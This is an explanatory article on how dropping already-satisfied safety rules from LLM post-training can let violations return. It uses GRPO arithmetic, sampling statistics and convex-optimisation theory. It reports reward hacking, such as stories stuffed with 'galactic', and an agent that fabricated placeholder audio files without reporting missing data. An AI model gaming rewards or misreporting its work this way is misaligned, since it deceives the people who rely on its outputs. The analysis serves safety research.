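# The risks of dropping satisfied safety rules from an AI system's training

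## What retiring a satisfied rule means

After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behavior in a second phase called post-training. They do this partly with written rules, such as giving no instructions for making weapons, not deleting files without permission, and answering in the language of the question. The list can grow long, and after a while the model satisfies many of the rules every time anyone checks. Training on a satisfied rule uses computation and seems to have no further effect, so developers sometimes retire the rule, which means removing it from the set that currently affects training. They can restore it later. The risk is that further training can bring the violations back when no training signal remains to correct them.

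*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case of retiring a satisfied rule. The team trained a language model to write short stories and scored them with a reward model, a second model fitted to human choices between pairs of stories. Training can exploit this kind of score, and when the team trained on the score alone, almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Their remedy, Dynalize, adds and removes penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent stories and may write one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model appears to favour. A judge model checks new stories against the current penalties, and Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the stories sampled in a step triggers it.

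The method added a penalty titled "Excessive length inflation" at step 25. The penalty later dropped off the list, and the method added it again at step 45 because overlong stories had appeared in response to at least two different prompts. At step 30 the method had added a similar penalty, "Excessive length inflation with plot repetition". A filter rejects any candidate that overlaps with a penalty already in force, so the original had probably dropped off by then.

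Overlong stories are harmless, and this was a single run, with no parallel run that kept the penalty. The sample that led to the penalty's removal may also have missed the habit. In the team's other experiment, on replies by a clinical counsellor, no penalty returned under its old name, but three separate penalties for unrequested lectures on psychology were added at steps 25, 102 and 177.

### How a rule enters training

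The length penalty worked by lowering a score. Developers also give models rules in other ways, and what they have to remove to retire a rule depends on how they gave it to the model.

Many rules enter training as criteria in a rubric, a list of written requirements for a response. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the criteria signed weights, so a desired property raises the score and a forbidden one lowers it.

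Dynalize leaves the main reward alone and subtracts from it. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, and h_j is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour that penalty j describes and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the penalties in force. The team fixed λ, the size of the penalty for one violation, at 0.5. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) attaches penalties to an agent's individual actions, such as a shell command that destroys files, and uses a program with fixed rules instead of a judge model to check for violations.

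Optimisation theory has a stricter version of the same idea, which treats each rule as a constraint and looks for the best solution that breaks none of them. Wei, Haskell and Zhao (2019), in *An Inexact Primal-Dual Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Programming*, write such a problem as the objective plus each constraint's violation times a weight, called the constraint's multiplier. The developers of Dynalize chose its λ in advance, whereas the multiplier is found by solving the problem, and it is zero for an inactive constraint, meaning one that does not affect the solution.

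Developers can also teach a rule through training data, without scoring the model on it. They include conversations in which an assistant turns down a harmful request, and the model learns to imitate them. Omitting even one such dataset can have serious effects. Fortune (2025) reported that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would help to plan terrorist attacks if prompted, and that the company said it had largely mitigated the problem by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes the company as saying that this was the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts (a system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Anthropic had not chosen to retire the rule, and it found the omission only while investigating why the model complied.

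### The written and the working specification

A developer therefore has a written specification, which is everything it has set down, and a working specification, which is the part that affects training now. In the counselling run, Dynalize had accepted 20 penalties by step 200, but at any step the judge applied only those still on the active list, which Baldo and colleagues call the buffer. Penalties for the most common habits stayed in the buffer to the end because those habits persisted at a low rate. Several rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties then left the buffer.

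Other systems retire criteria at different points. Guan and colleagues sample eight responses to each query and remove a criterion from the query's pool once all eight show the desired behaviour. The pool holds at most ten criteria, so removing one makes room for another. They also keep a separate set of base criteria permanently, however well the model does on them. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) are stricter and count a criterion as valid only if the sampled responses differ on it.

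Retiring a rule changes the working specification but not the written one, so someone who reads the document afterward cannot tell that the rule is no longer in force.

### One rule and eight rollouts

Most of these systems use group-relative training, a form of reinforcement learning whose best-known algorithm is GRPO. The policy (the model being trained) produces several responses to one prompt, called rollouts, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get its advantage, which measures how good the rollout is compared with the others in its group. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

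Suppose there are eight rollouts and a rule that gives one point to any rollout that satisfies it. All eight do. The rule adds 1 to every reward, so it also adds 1 to the average, and the subtraction removes it. If t_i is what rollout i earns from everything else and t̄ is the average of those earnings, the advantage is

(t_i + 1) − (t̄ + 1) = t_i − t̄

Without the rule, the advantage is also t_i − t̄, so keeping the rule and dropping it give the same update. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides this advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The updates are still the same, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the standard deviation.

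Rubrics that divide the score by the total weight of their criteria are an exception. Suppose a rubric has three equal criteria and every rollout satisfies the same one. Retiring that criterion widens the gap between two rollouts that differ on one of the others from 0.33 to 0.5, so the rubric counts for more relative to any other reward in the sum. *MetaRubric* (2026) normalises scores in this way and recomputes the normalisation whenever the weights change.

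Suppose that at a later step one of the eight rollouts breaks the rule. If the rule is still in force, its scores are seven ones and a zero, which average 7/8. The violating rollout gets 0 − 7/8 = −0.875 from the rule, and each of the others gets 1 − 7/8 = +0.125. If the developer has retired the rule, no rollout gets anything from it, and the rest of the reward determines whether training reinforces the violation. Suppose also that breaking the rule makes the task easier, so the violating rollout scores 1.0 on the task and the others score 0.5.

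| | Violating rollout | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the task | +0.4375 | −0.0625 |
| Advantage from the rule | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Total with the rule in force | −0.4375 | +0.0625 |
| Total with the rule retired | +0.4375 | −0.0625 |

Retiring the rule flips the sign of the violating rollout's advantage, so the update makes the violation more common instead of rarer. More generally, if a violation gains Δ on the task and the rule has weight w, the violating rollout's advantage in this group is 7/8 × (Δ − w). The rule suppresses violations only while w is greater than Δ, and retiring it sets w to zero. If Δ is zero or negative, retiring the rule creates no new incentive to break it.

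A good deal depends on whether breaking the rule increases the model's reward. For some rules it clearly does. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model trained to reason in the language of the question. Without the reward for language consistency, its accuracy went up and it answered every question in English. In a similar comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*, language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without such a reward and held steady with one, though coding performance was slightly worse. Li and Shi find that agents rewarded only for the outcome break rules of conduct, such as the rule against repeating a request that someone has just refused, in nearly every episode. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, reports that a search agent began to spam its tools when the reward had no behavioural terms.

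All four compare training under a rule with training that never had it. They show that the pull towards violation exists, but not how fast it acts on a model that already complies. The arithmetic above cannot determine that speed either.

### Why developers retire rules anyway

Judging responses takes a lot of computation. Each Dynalize run produces 512 responses a step for 200 steps, or about 100,000 in all, and a judge model with 35 billion parameters has to evaluate them. Baldo and colleagues save time by checking all penalties in a single pass, since twenty separate checks per response would have meant about two million checks. Checking can also cause delays when a program does it. In theorem-proving experiments by Li and Shi, the graphics processor generated a step in milliseconds and then waited seconds for the proof checker, so it was idle more than 90% of the time.

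A nearly satisfied rule can also take up too much of the update. Some methods standardise each reward separately before adding them up. If one rollout in eight breaks a rule, that rollout then gets a score of about −2.65 on it, as large as if the rule were the hardest part of the task. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each objective's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the possible reward that the current batch already earns and γ sets the strength of the discount. With γ at 1, an objective at 99% keeps a hundredth of its weight. Accuracy on the harder objective improved in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the easier objectives stayed near their earlier levels. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight between rubric criteria in a similar way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no constraint to preserve what the model has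 already learned. But because the method recomputes s from every batch, a rule that the model starts to break more often regains some of its weight, which would not happen if the rule had been deleted.

Continuing to train on a satisfied rule can also do harm. In one set of experiments, Li and Shi saw agents drift into over-compliant, bloated episodes when the rule-based rewards stayed on after the agents had mastered the rules. They advise fading out the rewards once compliance saturates, and they consider this safe.

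Instructions can also conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) scores how hard it is to follow two instructions at once and finds that the average conflict rises as the number of instructions goes from two to ten. Pairwise scores understate the difficulty of following many instructions at once. If one instruction restricts a response's total word count, another its number of sentences, and a third the length of each sentence, following all three is harder than following any two.

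The last reason is that long lists dilute attention. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured this with very simple rules, each of which said to replace one given word with another in a meaningless text. Over 642,430 trials, each a place where a rule applied, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text called for a replacement, the figure fell to 18 or 19. Kutomanov also reviews tests on other models. In a 2025 test of 20 models, the best one followed 68% of its instructions when given 500. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on lists of 10 to 160 rules, and by 80 rules practically every answer from every model broke at least one. A model can do this badly even if it follows each rule fairly reliably, since one that follows each of 80 independent rules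 95% of the time will produce an answer with no violations in fewer than one case in fifty.

These tests all put the rules in the model's prompt, but a rule in a reward usually doesn't appear in the policy's prompt. The finding applies more directly to the judge, which in a set-up like Dynalize's has to work through the whole list at once. It supports using a shorter list or several judge passes there.

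### Constraint generation

Mathematicians faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Some optimisation problems have too many constraints to enforce at once, sometimes infinitely many, but only a few of them affect the solution. Constraint generation handles these problems in a loop, and each step has a counterpart in managing a list of rules.

1. Solve the problem with a small selection of the constraints, the working set. The counterpart is training the model against the working specification.
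2. Check the solution against the constraints left out and look for violations. The developer would sample fresh rollouts and have a judge score them on the retired rules.
3. Add the violated constraints to the working set and, in some versions, drop inactive ones. The developer restores the rules that the model broke and may retire others.
4. Solve again, and stop when the check finds no violation. The developer resumes training, and treats the model as finished only when it passes on every rule, retired ones included.

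Wei and colleagues distinguish exchange methods, which add and drop constraints from round to round, from cutting-plane methods, which never drop any. One exchange method keeps only the active constraints with a positive multiplier, which comes closest to a developer retiring every rule that currently has no effect on training.

Dynalize closely resembles this loop but lacks most of step 2. The model that writes penalties receives the rollouts and the active penalties, but no record of the retired ones. A retired penalty comes back only if that model detects the habit again in a sample of 32, as it happened to do for the overlong stories.

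The mapping is an analogy that developers would have to test before relying on it. A solver finds the best solution for its working set, whereas a training run moves the model only a limited distance from where it started. The solver's check is exact in the textbook case, but a judge works from samples and makes mistakes. Wei and colleagues also assume that the objective and constraints are convex, which roughly means that a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks don't meet this condition. The paper further assumes that some solution satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which may not be true if the rules conflict. In that case, no amount of restoring rules and retraining will produce a model that passes every check.

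## Deciding whether a rule is inactive

Before dropping a rule, a developer has to decide whether it is inactive. In constrained optimisation, the solver computes a multiplier for each constraint, and a multiplier of zero means the constraint is inactive. Training a language model produces no such number, so the developer has only a log of scores, and a model can consistently pass a rule for several different reasons.

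*ARISE* (Feng, Fang et al., 2026) describes an agent that needed audio from a text-to-speech tool. The tool returned test metadata and no audio, and the agent wrote placeholder files instead of investigating. In the paper's training method, also called ARISE, a second model reviews the agent's attempts. It wrote a criterion for such cases. The agent passes if it notices that the data is missing and then either looks for another way to get it or reports that it cannot. It fails if it fabricates a substitute without inspecting the tool's response. When the criterion applied, the agent passed 25.7% of the time at step 50, 43.2% at step 60 and 97.2% at step 100. ARISE then retired the criterion. Whether retiring it was safe depends on why the agent was passing.

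### Four explanations for a run of passes

The agent may satisfy the rule because it has nothing to gain by breaking it. If fabricating a file earns nothing from the rest of the reward, then Δ, the gain from a violation in the earlier arithmetic, is zero or negative, so retiring the rule creates no incentive to break it. Only this case corresponds to a constraint with a multiplier of zero.

The agent may instead satisfy the rule only because training enforces it. Suppose the program that checks the finished task sometimes accepts a placeholder file. The policy occasionally submits one, the rule lowers that rollout's reward, and the behaviour stays rare. In the training steps between these attempts, all eight rollouts satisfy the rule, so it adds nothing to the update, just as if it were inactive. Checking whether a rule affects the current update therefore cannot distinguish a rule that is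 no longer needed from one that is still suppressing a behaviour.

The prompts may also never have tested the rule. For example, an agent whose tools always work never encounters missing data that it could fabricate. Prohibitions are especially prone to this problem, because a judge looking for a forbidden act will find none if nothing prompted it. EvoRubric, the method of Guan and colleagues, counts a criterion that penalises an error as saturated when all eight responses avoid the error, but they may avoid it because the question gave them no opportunity to make it.

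The last explanation is that the judge scored violations as passes. If so, the log is wrong, and the model may be breaking the rule regularly.

### How many passes are enough

Suppose the policy satisfies a rule with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that eight rollouts all pass is then p^8, which is 17% when p is 0.8 and 43% when p is 0.9. So the model will often pass all eight even if it breaks the rule in one of ten attempts on average. The table gives the probability of seeing no violations for other violation rates and sample sizes.

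| True violation rate | 8 rollouts | 24 rollouts | 300 rollouts | 30,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 79% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% | 5% |

Repeated checks increase the risk if a single clean group is enough to retire a rule. EvoRubric goes through its training queries four times, so a criterion that enters a query's pool on the first pass faces up to three later checks. The chance that at least one comes out clean is 42% if p stays at 0.8 and 82% if it stays at 0.9. Requiring three clean groups in a row lowers the chance of retiring the rule to 0.5% and 8%, respectively.

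The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the violation rate after a clean record. If the true rate is q, then n independent trials show no violation with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good when n is large. Eight clean trials leave the bound at 31%, 300 put it near 1%, and 30,000 put it near 0.01%. How low the bound has to be depends on the rule. If a model receives a million relevant requests a day, a violation rate of 1% means 10,000 violations daily and a rate of 0.01% means 100. Even 100 a day may be unacceptable for a rule about weapons, though tolerable for one about tone.

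In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) used real scores to measure how often small groups make a criterion look saturated when it is not. They trained a model with four billion parameters to write video scripts, and their method replaces a criterion once eight scripts for the same query all get full marks on it. When they drew smaller groups from existing sets of eight scores, false saturation occurred at a rate of 13.2% in groups of four and 4.73% in groups of six. This comparison assumes that the result from all eight scores is correct, so it cannot show how often eight are too few.

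In another experiment, Tian and colleagues took 940 occasions on which the method had replaced criteria because all eight scripts met them. At the end of the first pass through the data, they sampled eight fresh scripts for each query and scored them on the old criteria. All eight got full marks again in only 56.0% of cases, rising to 66.3% at the end of training. Part of the fall from 100% is a selection effect, because some of the original groups passed by luck and fresh scripts would not always pass. Part may be a real decline after the criteria were removed. The two causes are hard to separate because Tian and colleagues report this check only for runs that replaced criteria, and not for the models they trained on fixed rubrics, which kept the old criteria. However, the later rise does not look like a steady decline.

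At the first of these checks, 86.6% of the individual scripts got full marks. If every query had that same success rate and the scripts were independent, every script would have gotten full marks in only about 32% of the groups. The actual figure was 56.0%, which suggests that the failures cluster in certain queries, a pattern that the average pass rate doesn't show.

Rollouts from one prompt often resemble each other, so they are not independent. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RACE, that checks for this. RACE finds groups of rollouts whose rewards barely differ, then measures how much the responses vary in wording and meaning. If the responses are nearly the same on both measures, RACE leaves the group out of the policy update. If they vary, it attributes the similar rewards to the rubric and saves the group to train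 the model that writes rubrics.

The rewards within a group are often all the same. In a preliminary run that alternated between training the policy and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule, Chen and colleagues found this in 27% to 32% of groups at the checkpoints up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000.

Eight nearly identical responses provide little more evidence than one. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of rollouts, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between rollouts from the same prompt. With eight rollouts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 300 rollouts count as about 67 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 4.5%. Using 300 different prompts with one rollout each avoids most of this loss.

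### Testing the explanations

Even a large sample doesn't show why the policy complies. Dynalize dropped its length penalty after a step in which none of the 512 stories triggered it. If those stories were independent and the judge made no mistakes, that put the violation rate below 0.6%, yet the penalty soon came back. Either the judge had missed some overlong stories, or the policy wrote more of them once the penalty was gone.

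A trial branch can show whether enforcement is keeping the policy compliant. The developer copies the training run at a checkpoint, including the optimiser state, random seed and data order. One copy continues with the rule and the other without it. After a set number of steps, the developer samples fresh responses from both and has the same judge score them on the rule. If violations rise only in the copy without the rule, enforcement was preventing them. If neither copy breaks the rule, the rule was inactive for at least that stretch of training on that data.

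The branch has to run long enough for a difference to appear. Tian and colleagues used the same design to compare an old rubric with a revised one, and the average gap in script quality was 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after twenty. Stopping at five steps would have missed most of that gap, though rule violations may not change at the same pace as quality scores.

Running a separate branch for every rule on a long list would take a lot of compute, so a developer could drop a batch of candidates in one branch and examine them individually only if violations appear. As a first screen, the developer can estimate Δ directly, which takes less compute. The developer instructs the model to break the rule, scores the responses with the rest of the reward, and compares those scores with the scores of compliant responses to the same prompts. If the violations score higher, retiring the rule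 would reward them. If they score the same or lower, the rule is a better candidate for retirement, though the policy may later find a way to break it that scores higher than the one the developer elicited.

If the prompts may not have tested a rule, the developer should count only the rollouts that gave the model a chance to break it. If there were 100 of these among 30,000 rollouts and the model never broke the rule, the upper bound on its violation rate is 3%, not 0.01%. ARISE makes this count possible because its judge can return "not applicable" as well as pass or fail, and Feng and colleagues leave those verdicts out of the pass rate. A criterion that never applied has no pass rate, so the method cannot retire it on that basis. However, the formula requires only one applicable case, so a handful of easy ones could be enough to retire a criterion.

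The developer can then write prompts in which breaking the rule is the easiest way to finish the task or is what the user asks for. For the rule about missing data, the prompts might include tools that fail without an error message and a final check that looks only for a file with the right name. The prompts need a control, which could be an earlier checkpoint known to break the rule. ARISE's agent failed in about three out of four applicable cases at step 50. If that version passes the new prompts, they are too easy, and a pass by the current version is little evidence that it follows the rule.

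Testing the judge requires responses deliberately made to break the rule. *MetaRubric* reports a test that took responses given credit for meeting a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. An accurate judge would then withdraw the credit, but the two judges tested kept it in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases.

Errors on this scale undermine the arithmetic above. Suppose a policy breaks a rule half the time and the judge passes 82% of the violations. Each rollout then passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91, and all eight pass in 47% of groups, compared with 0.4% under a perfect judge. Adding rollouts also helps less than it would with a perfect judge, because the upper bound becomes 3/(n × s), where s is the share of violations the judge catches. Three hundred clean verdicts from a judge that catches 18% of violations give an upper bound of 5.6%.

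The deletion test removed required content, and a judge may be better at noticing forbidden content than missing content. Detection rates probably also differ from rule to rule. A developer would therefore need to plant violations of each rule it plans to retire and use the fraction the judge catches as s for that rule.

### How current systems retire criteria

Systems that retire criteria automatically rely mostly on scores that training already produces. They differ in the grounds for removing a criterion and in how much evidence they require.

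DR Tulu, a system that writes long answers to research questions, uses a pool of evolving criteria. Tian and colleagues rebuilt its method for their video scripts. A language model proposes one to five new criteria for the query after seeing eight responses and the current pool. The judge then scores the eight responses on the initial criteria, the pool and the new proposals together. The method drops every evolving criterion on which all eight scores are equal and keeps the five with the largest spread from the rest. The initial criteria are permanent. The method can therefore drop an evolving criterion after a single group of eight responses, and it can do so even when their scores on it differ, if five other evolving criteria have a larger spread.

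EvoRubric's rule is closer to a test of compliance, because equal scores alone don't lead to removal. If all eight responses fail a criterion, EvoRubric leaves it out of the score for that step but keeps it in the pool. When the pool is full, EvoRubric also removes the oldest criteria, whether or not responses meet them. Each query has two to eight base criteria that are permanent. In the main experiments, the model wrote these itself before reinforcement learning began, so a criterion's being permanent doesn't mean it is important for safety.

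*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching the web. All questions share a pool of at most six criteria, two of which are in use at any step. A judge compares pairs of search attempts on each criterion and declares a win, a tie or a loss. ARBOR retires a criterion when the variance of these scores has been below 0.05 on more than five consecutive uses. It also retires a criterion if its scores, over its whole period of use, correlate negatively with the quality of the final answers. Liu and colleagues note that a criterion may stop separating attempts because the policy has uniformly mastered the behaviour or because it uniformly fails. Their pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, since two attempts that both break a rule can tie just as two that follow it can.

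*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a slower procedure while training a model on the test questions themselves, without reference answers. For each question, it stores examples of good, middling and bad responses. It rates each criterion by how much its scores vary across these examples and how well they reproduce the good-to-bad order. When a question has at least four criteria, SERPO marks the lowest-ranked ones as at risk and deletes any that stay at risk for three consecutive rounds.

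The reset protects a criterion from one or two unlucky rounds. Stored responses also help, because bad ones from earlier in training preserve some variation until newer ones displace them. But the ranking is relative, so in a pool of four or more criteria at least one is always at risk, however useful they all are. A rule that every stored response obeys has no variation, so it gets the lowest possible rating.

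ARISE reviews its criteria every ten steps and retires those with a pass rate of at least 0.9 over that period. Each criterion comes with written advice for the agent, which the method adds to the agent's prompt if the pass rate is 0.3 or below. Between the two thresholds, it keeps the criterion but leaves the advice out of the prompt. Over 150 steps, the method introduced 36 criteria and retired 21 of them.

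Ten steps of ARISE produce 2,560 rollouts, so its estimates can use far more evidence than a group of eight provides. Its weak point is the threshold, which retires criteria that could still correct some failures. If the agent passes a criterion 90% of the time on every task, 57% of groups of eight still contain at least one failure. At 97.2%, the pass rate at which ARISE retired the criterion on missing data, about 20% do. However, Feng and colleagues found that pass rates for three other retired criteria stayed above 90% at later checkpoints.

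Pass rates can also fall again while a criterion is still in force. Another ARISE criterion requires the agent to read the error message and correct its input after a tool rejects it. The agent's pass rate was 67.8% at step 90, 89.6% at step 120 and 81.1% at step 150. If the rate at step 120 had been half a percentage point higher, the criterion would have been retired, even though the agent was failing it almost one time in five at step 150.

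The table compares how the five systems treat a criterion on which all the responses agree.

| System | Evidence for removal | All responses pass | All responses fail | Protected criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, as rebuilt for scripts | One group of 8 | Dropped | Dropped | Initial criteria |
| EvoRubric | One group of 8 | Removed | Kept, but not scored | Base criteria |
| ARBOR | More than 5 uses in a row | Removed | Removed | None |
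| SERPO | 3 rounds in a row | At risk | At risk | Pools of three or fewer |
| ARISE | All applicable rollouts in 10 steps | Retired | Kept, with advice to the agent | None |

Researchers built these systems mostly to improve the quality of responses, such as medical answers, scripts, web searches and computer tasks, and this explains much of their design. RACE is right to look for a better rubric when varied answers all get the same quality score, because the rubric is probably too coarse, but when varied answers all obey a safety rule, the rule is working as intended. DR Tulu, ARBOR and SERPO measure only whether a criterion helps to rank responses. The policy may stop satisfying a criterion once it is removed, even if that criterion no longer helped with ranking.

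Wrongly retiring a criterion about plot makes some scripts slightly worse, and the method may well generate a similar criterion later. Losing a rule against a rare and serious harm could do more damage, and the violations that would justify restoring it may never appear in a sample of eight. EvoRubric separates permanent criteria from evolving ones, so a developer could make such rules permanent whatever their pass rate.

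### How much retirement contributes

Methods that retire criteria have produced better models than similar methods with fixed rubrics. In tests by Guan and colleagues, EvoRubric averaged 56.28 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 61.13 with a 14-billion-parameter model across five benchmarks and three training runs. These scores were 3.09 and 2.06 points above the strongest matched alternative. Annotators also compared responses to 50 medical prompts without knowing which model had written them. On safety, they judged 76% of comparisons with one alternative and 68% with another to be ties. These results show no sign of harm, but 50 prompts are too few to reveal a rare failure.

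It is difficult to say how much of the gain comes from retirement, because Guan and colleagues removed five components of their method one at a time, but the retirement of saturated criteria was not among them. When they removed the pool that carries criteria from one visit to the next, the smaller model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell by 2.87 points. When Liu and colleagues discarded each criterion after a single use, accuracy fell by between 1.0 and 2.7 points, depending on the size of the model. Both results favour keeping criteria for longer than one use, though neither shows whether a saturated criterion is worth keeping.

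In the script experiments, RARE's best version beat fixed rubrics by 3.82 points on a 100-point scale. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, a majority of raters preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13. Deleting the saturated criteria cannot have produced the immediate part of this gain. RARE keeps each rubric's total marks fixed, so a criterion on which all eight scripts get full marks cancels out of the update, as in the earlier arithmetic. The update changes because of the new criterion that replaces it.

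The wording of the replacement criteria mattered a good deal. In the best version, each new criterion penalised a flaw seen in the current scripts. A version that rewarded desirable qualities gained only 1.98 points, and one that mixed the two gained 2.65. All three versions retired criteria under the same rule, so nearly half of the largest gain depended on the content of the new criteria.

The trial branches that Tian and colleagues ran don't isolate the effect of retirement either. The branches tested a different version of RARE, in which all queries for one type of video share a rubric. The revision made easy criteria stricter and simplified overly difficult ones. At one checkpoint for each of the three types of video, one copy of the run continued with the old rubric and another with the revised one. The revised copies' advantage of 0.79 points after twenty steps is good evidence that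 the revisions helped, but no copy simply deleted the satisfied criteria.

Retiring criteria by spread alone did not help in this setting. The rebuilt DR Tulu method averaged 70.37 points, compared with 71.98 for fixed rubrics written for each query. Replacing criteria did not save computation either. The best version of RARE made 7.8% more calls to the judge and the rubric writer than training with fixed rubrics, because the judge had to score every replacement on the existing scripts.

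The most direct evidence for retiring criteria comes from Feng and colleagues. They trained a version of ARISE that used every criterion from the original run throughout training, and it did worse than the version that added and retired criteria along the way. But the version with fixed criteria applied them all from the first step, before the agent had shown the weaknesses that prompted them. It could have done worse because criteria were added too early, because they were never removed, or both. A run that added each criterion at its original time and then kept it would separate the two effects.

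## When retiring an inactive rule changes the result

When a developer has tested a rule and correctly found it inactive, removing it is guaranteed not to change the result if the problem is convex and the objective stays the same. Language-model training usually meets neither condition, so the guarantee usually doesn't apply.

### Slack and multipliers

A solver minimises an objective f(x) subject to rules of the form g(x) ≤ 0. In training, x would be the model's parameters and f the negative of the reward. The slack of a rule at x is −g(x), the room left before x breaks the rule. For example, if the objective is (x − 2)² and the rule is x ≥ 0, written as −x ≤ 0, the optimum is x = 2 and the rule's slack there is 2.

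A rule's multiplier limits how much a developer can improve the objective by loosening the rule. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that loosening a rule with multiplier λ from g(x) ≤ 0 to g(x) ≤ u lowers the best achievable objective by at most λu. If the multiplier is zero, loosening the rule gains nothing.

For every rule, the product of the multiplier and g(x*) is zero at the optimum x*, a property called complementary slackness. The derivation starts from the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus each g times its multiplier:

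L(x) = f(x) + Σ λ_i g_i(x)

In most convex problems, L reaches its minimum at x*, and that minimum equals f(x*), so the sum Σ λ_i g_i(x*) must be zero. No multiplier is negative and no g_i(x*) is positive, so no term in the sum is positive, and the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. A rule with slack therefore has a multiplier of zero, but a rule without slack can have one too. For example, if the objective is x² and the rule is x ≥ 0, the optimum is 0. The rule has no slack there, but its multiplier is zero because 0 would be the best point even without the rule.

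### The theorem for convex problems

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two points on the graph. Suppose f is convex, g is continuous, and the points allowed by the other rules form a convex set. If x* is the optimum with every rule in force and g(x*) < 0, then x* is still optimal without g.

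To prove it, suppose the opposite: some point y satisfies the other rules and has f(y) < f(x*). Move a small fraction t of the way from x* to y, arriving at z = (1 − t)x* + ty. This point satisfies the other rules because their set is convex. Because f is convex,

f(z) ≤ (1 − t)f(x*) + t·f(y) < f(x*)

Because g is continuous and negative at x*, it is also negative at z when t is small enough. So z satisfies every rule, including g, and is better than x*, which contradicts the assumption that x* is the optimum.

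*Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus* (Carlone, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) uses this argument for linear objectives. The argument also covers any finite number of slack rules removed together, since t can be small enough for all of them. The paper also cites a result that in a solvable convex problem with d variables, at most d rules would improve the optimum if removed individually, however long the list. A language model has billions of variables, so this limit does not narrow down a list of a hundred rules.

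The theorem guarantees that x* stays optimal, but not that it is the only optimum. Suppose f is flat between −1 and 1 and higher elsewhere, and the rule is x ≥ 0. A solver might return 0.5 with the rule and −0.5, which breaks it, once the rule is dropped. Similarly, when breaking a safety rule has no effect on task performance, training on the task alone favors neither breaking the rule nor following it.

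### When the objective changes

Developers add tasks, reweight rewards and replace reward models, and each of these changes f. In the example, suppose the developer adds a term w(x + 3)², which favours x = −3. The slope of the new objective is 2(x − 2) + 2w(x + 3), and setting it to zero gives the optimum without the rule:

x = (2 − 3w) / (1 + w)

This is negative when w is greater than 2/3. The rule then keeps the optimum at 0, and the multiplier equals the slope there, 6w − 4.

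| Weight w of the new term | Optimum without the rule | Optimum with the rule | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.33 | 0 | 8 |

In this example, the slack falls from 2 to 1 to 0.33 as w rises, so a developer who tracks it can see that the rule is getting closer to affecting the result. The multiplier can't be used this way because it stays at zero until the rule has an effect. A pass-or-fail test wouldn't show the slack shrinking either, since x = 2 and x = 0.33 both pass. The developer would need a graded measure, such as the probability the model assigns to a known violating response.

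At w = 1, the best objective value is 13 with the rule and 12.5 without it. Loosening the rule to x ≥ −0.1 lowers the value by 0.18, close to the estimate of 0.2 from the multiplier (2 × 0.1). If the developer replaces the rule with a penalty of ρ for each unit by which x falls below zero, ρ must be at least as large as the multiplier, 2, to keep the optimum at 0. With ρ = 1, the optimum moves to −0.25. Similarly, in the earlier example with eight rollouts, the rule's weight had to exceed the gain from a violation.

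Passing checks just after such a change can be misleading. Suppose w jumps from 0 to 1 while x is at 2, and gradient descent, which repeatedly moves x downhill in proportion to the slope, continues with a step size of 0.1. The next four values of x are 1.0, 0.4, 0.04 and −0.176. The first three satisfy the rule and the fourth violates it. The theorem doesn't apply to the first three points because none of them is an optimum, and it doesn't apply to a policy in the middle of training for the same reason.

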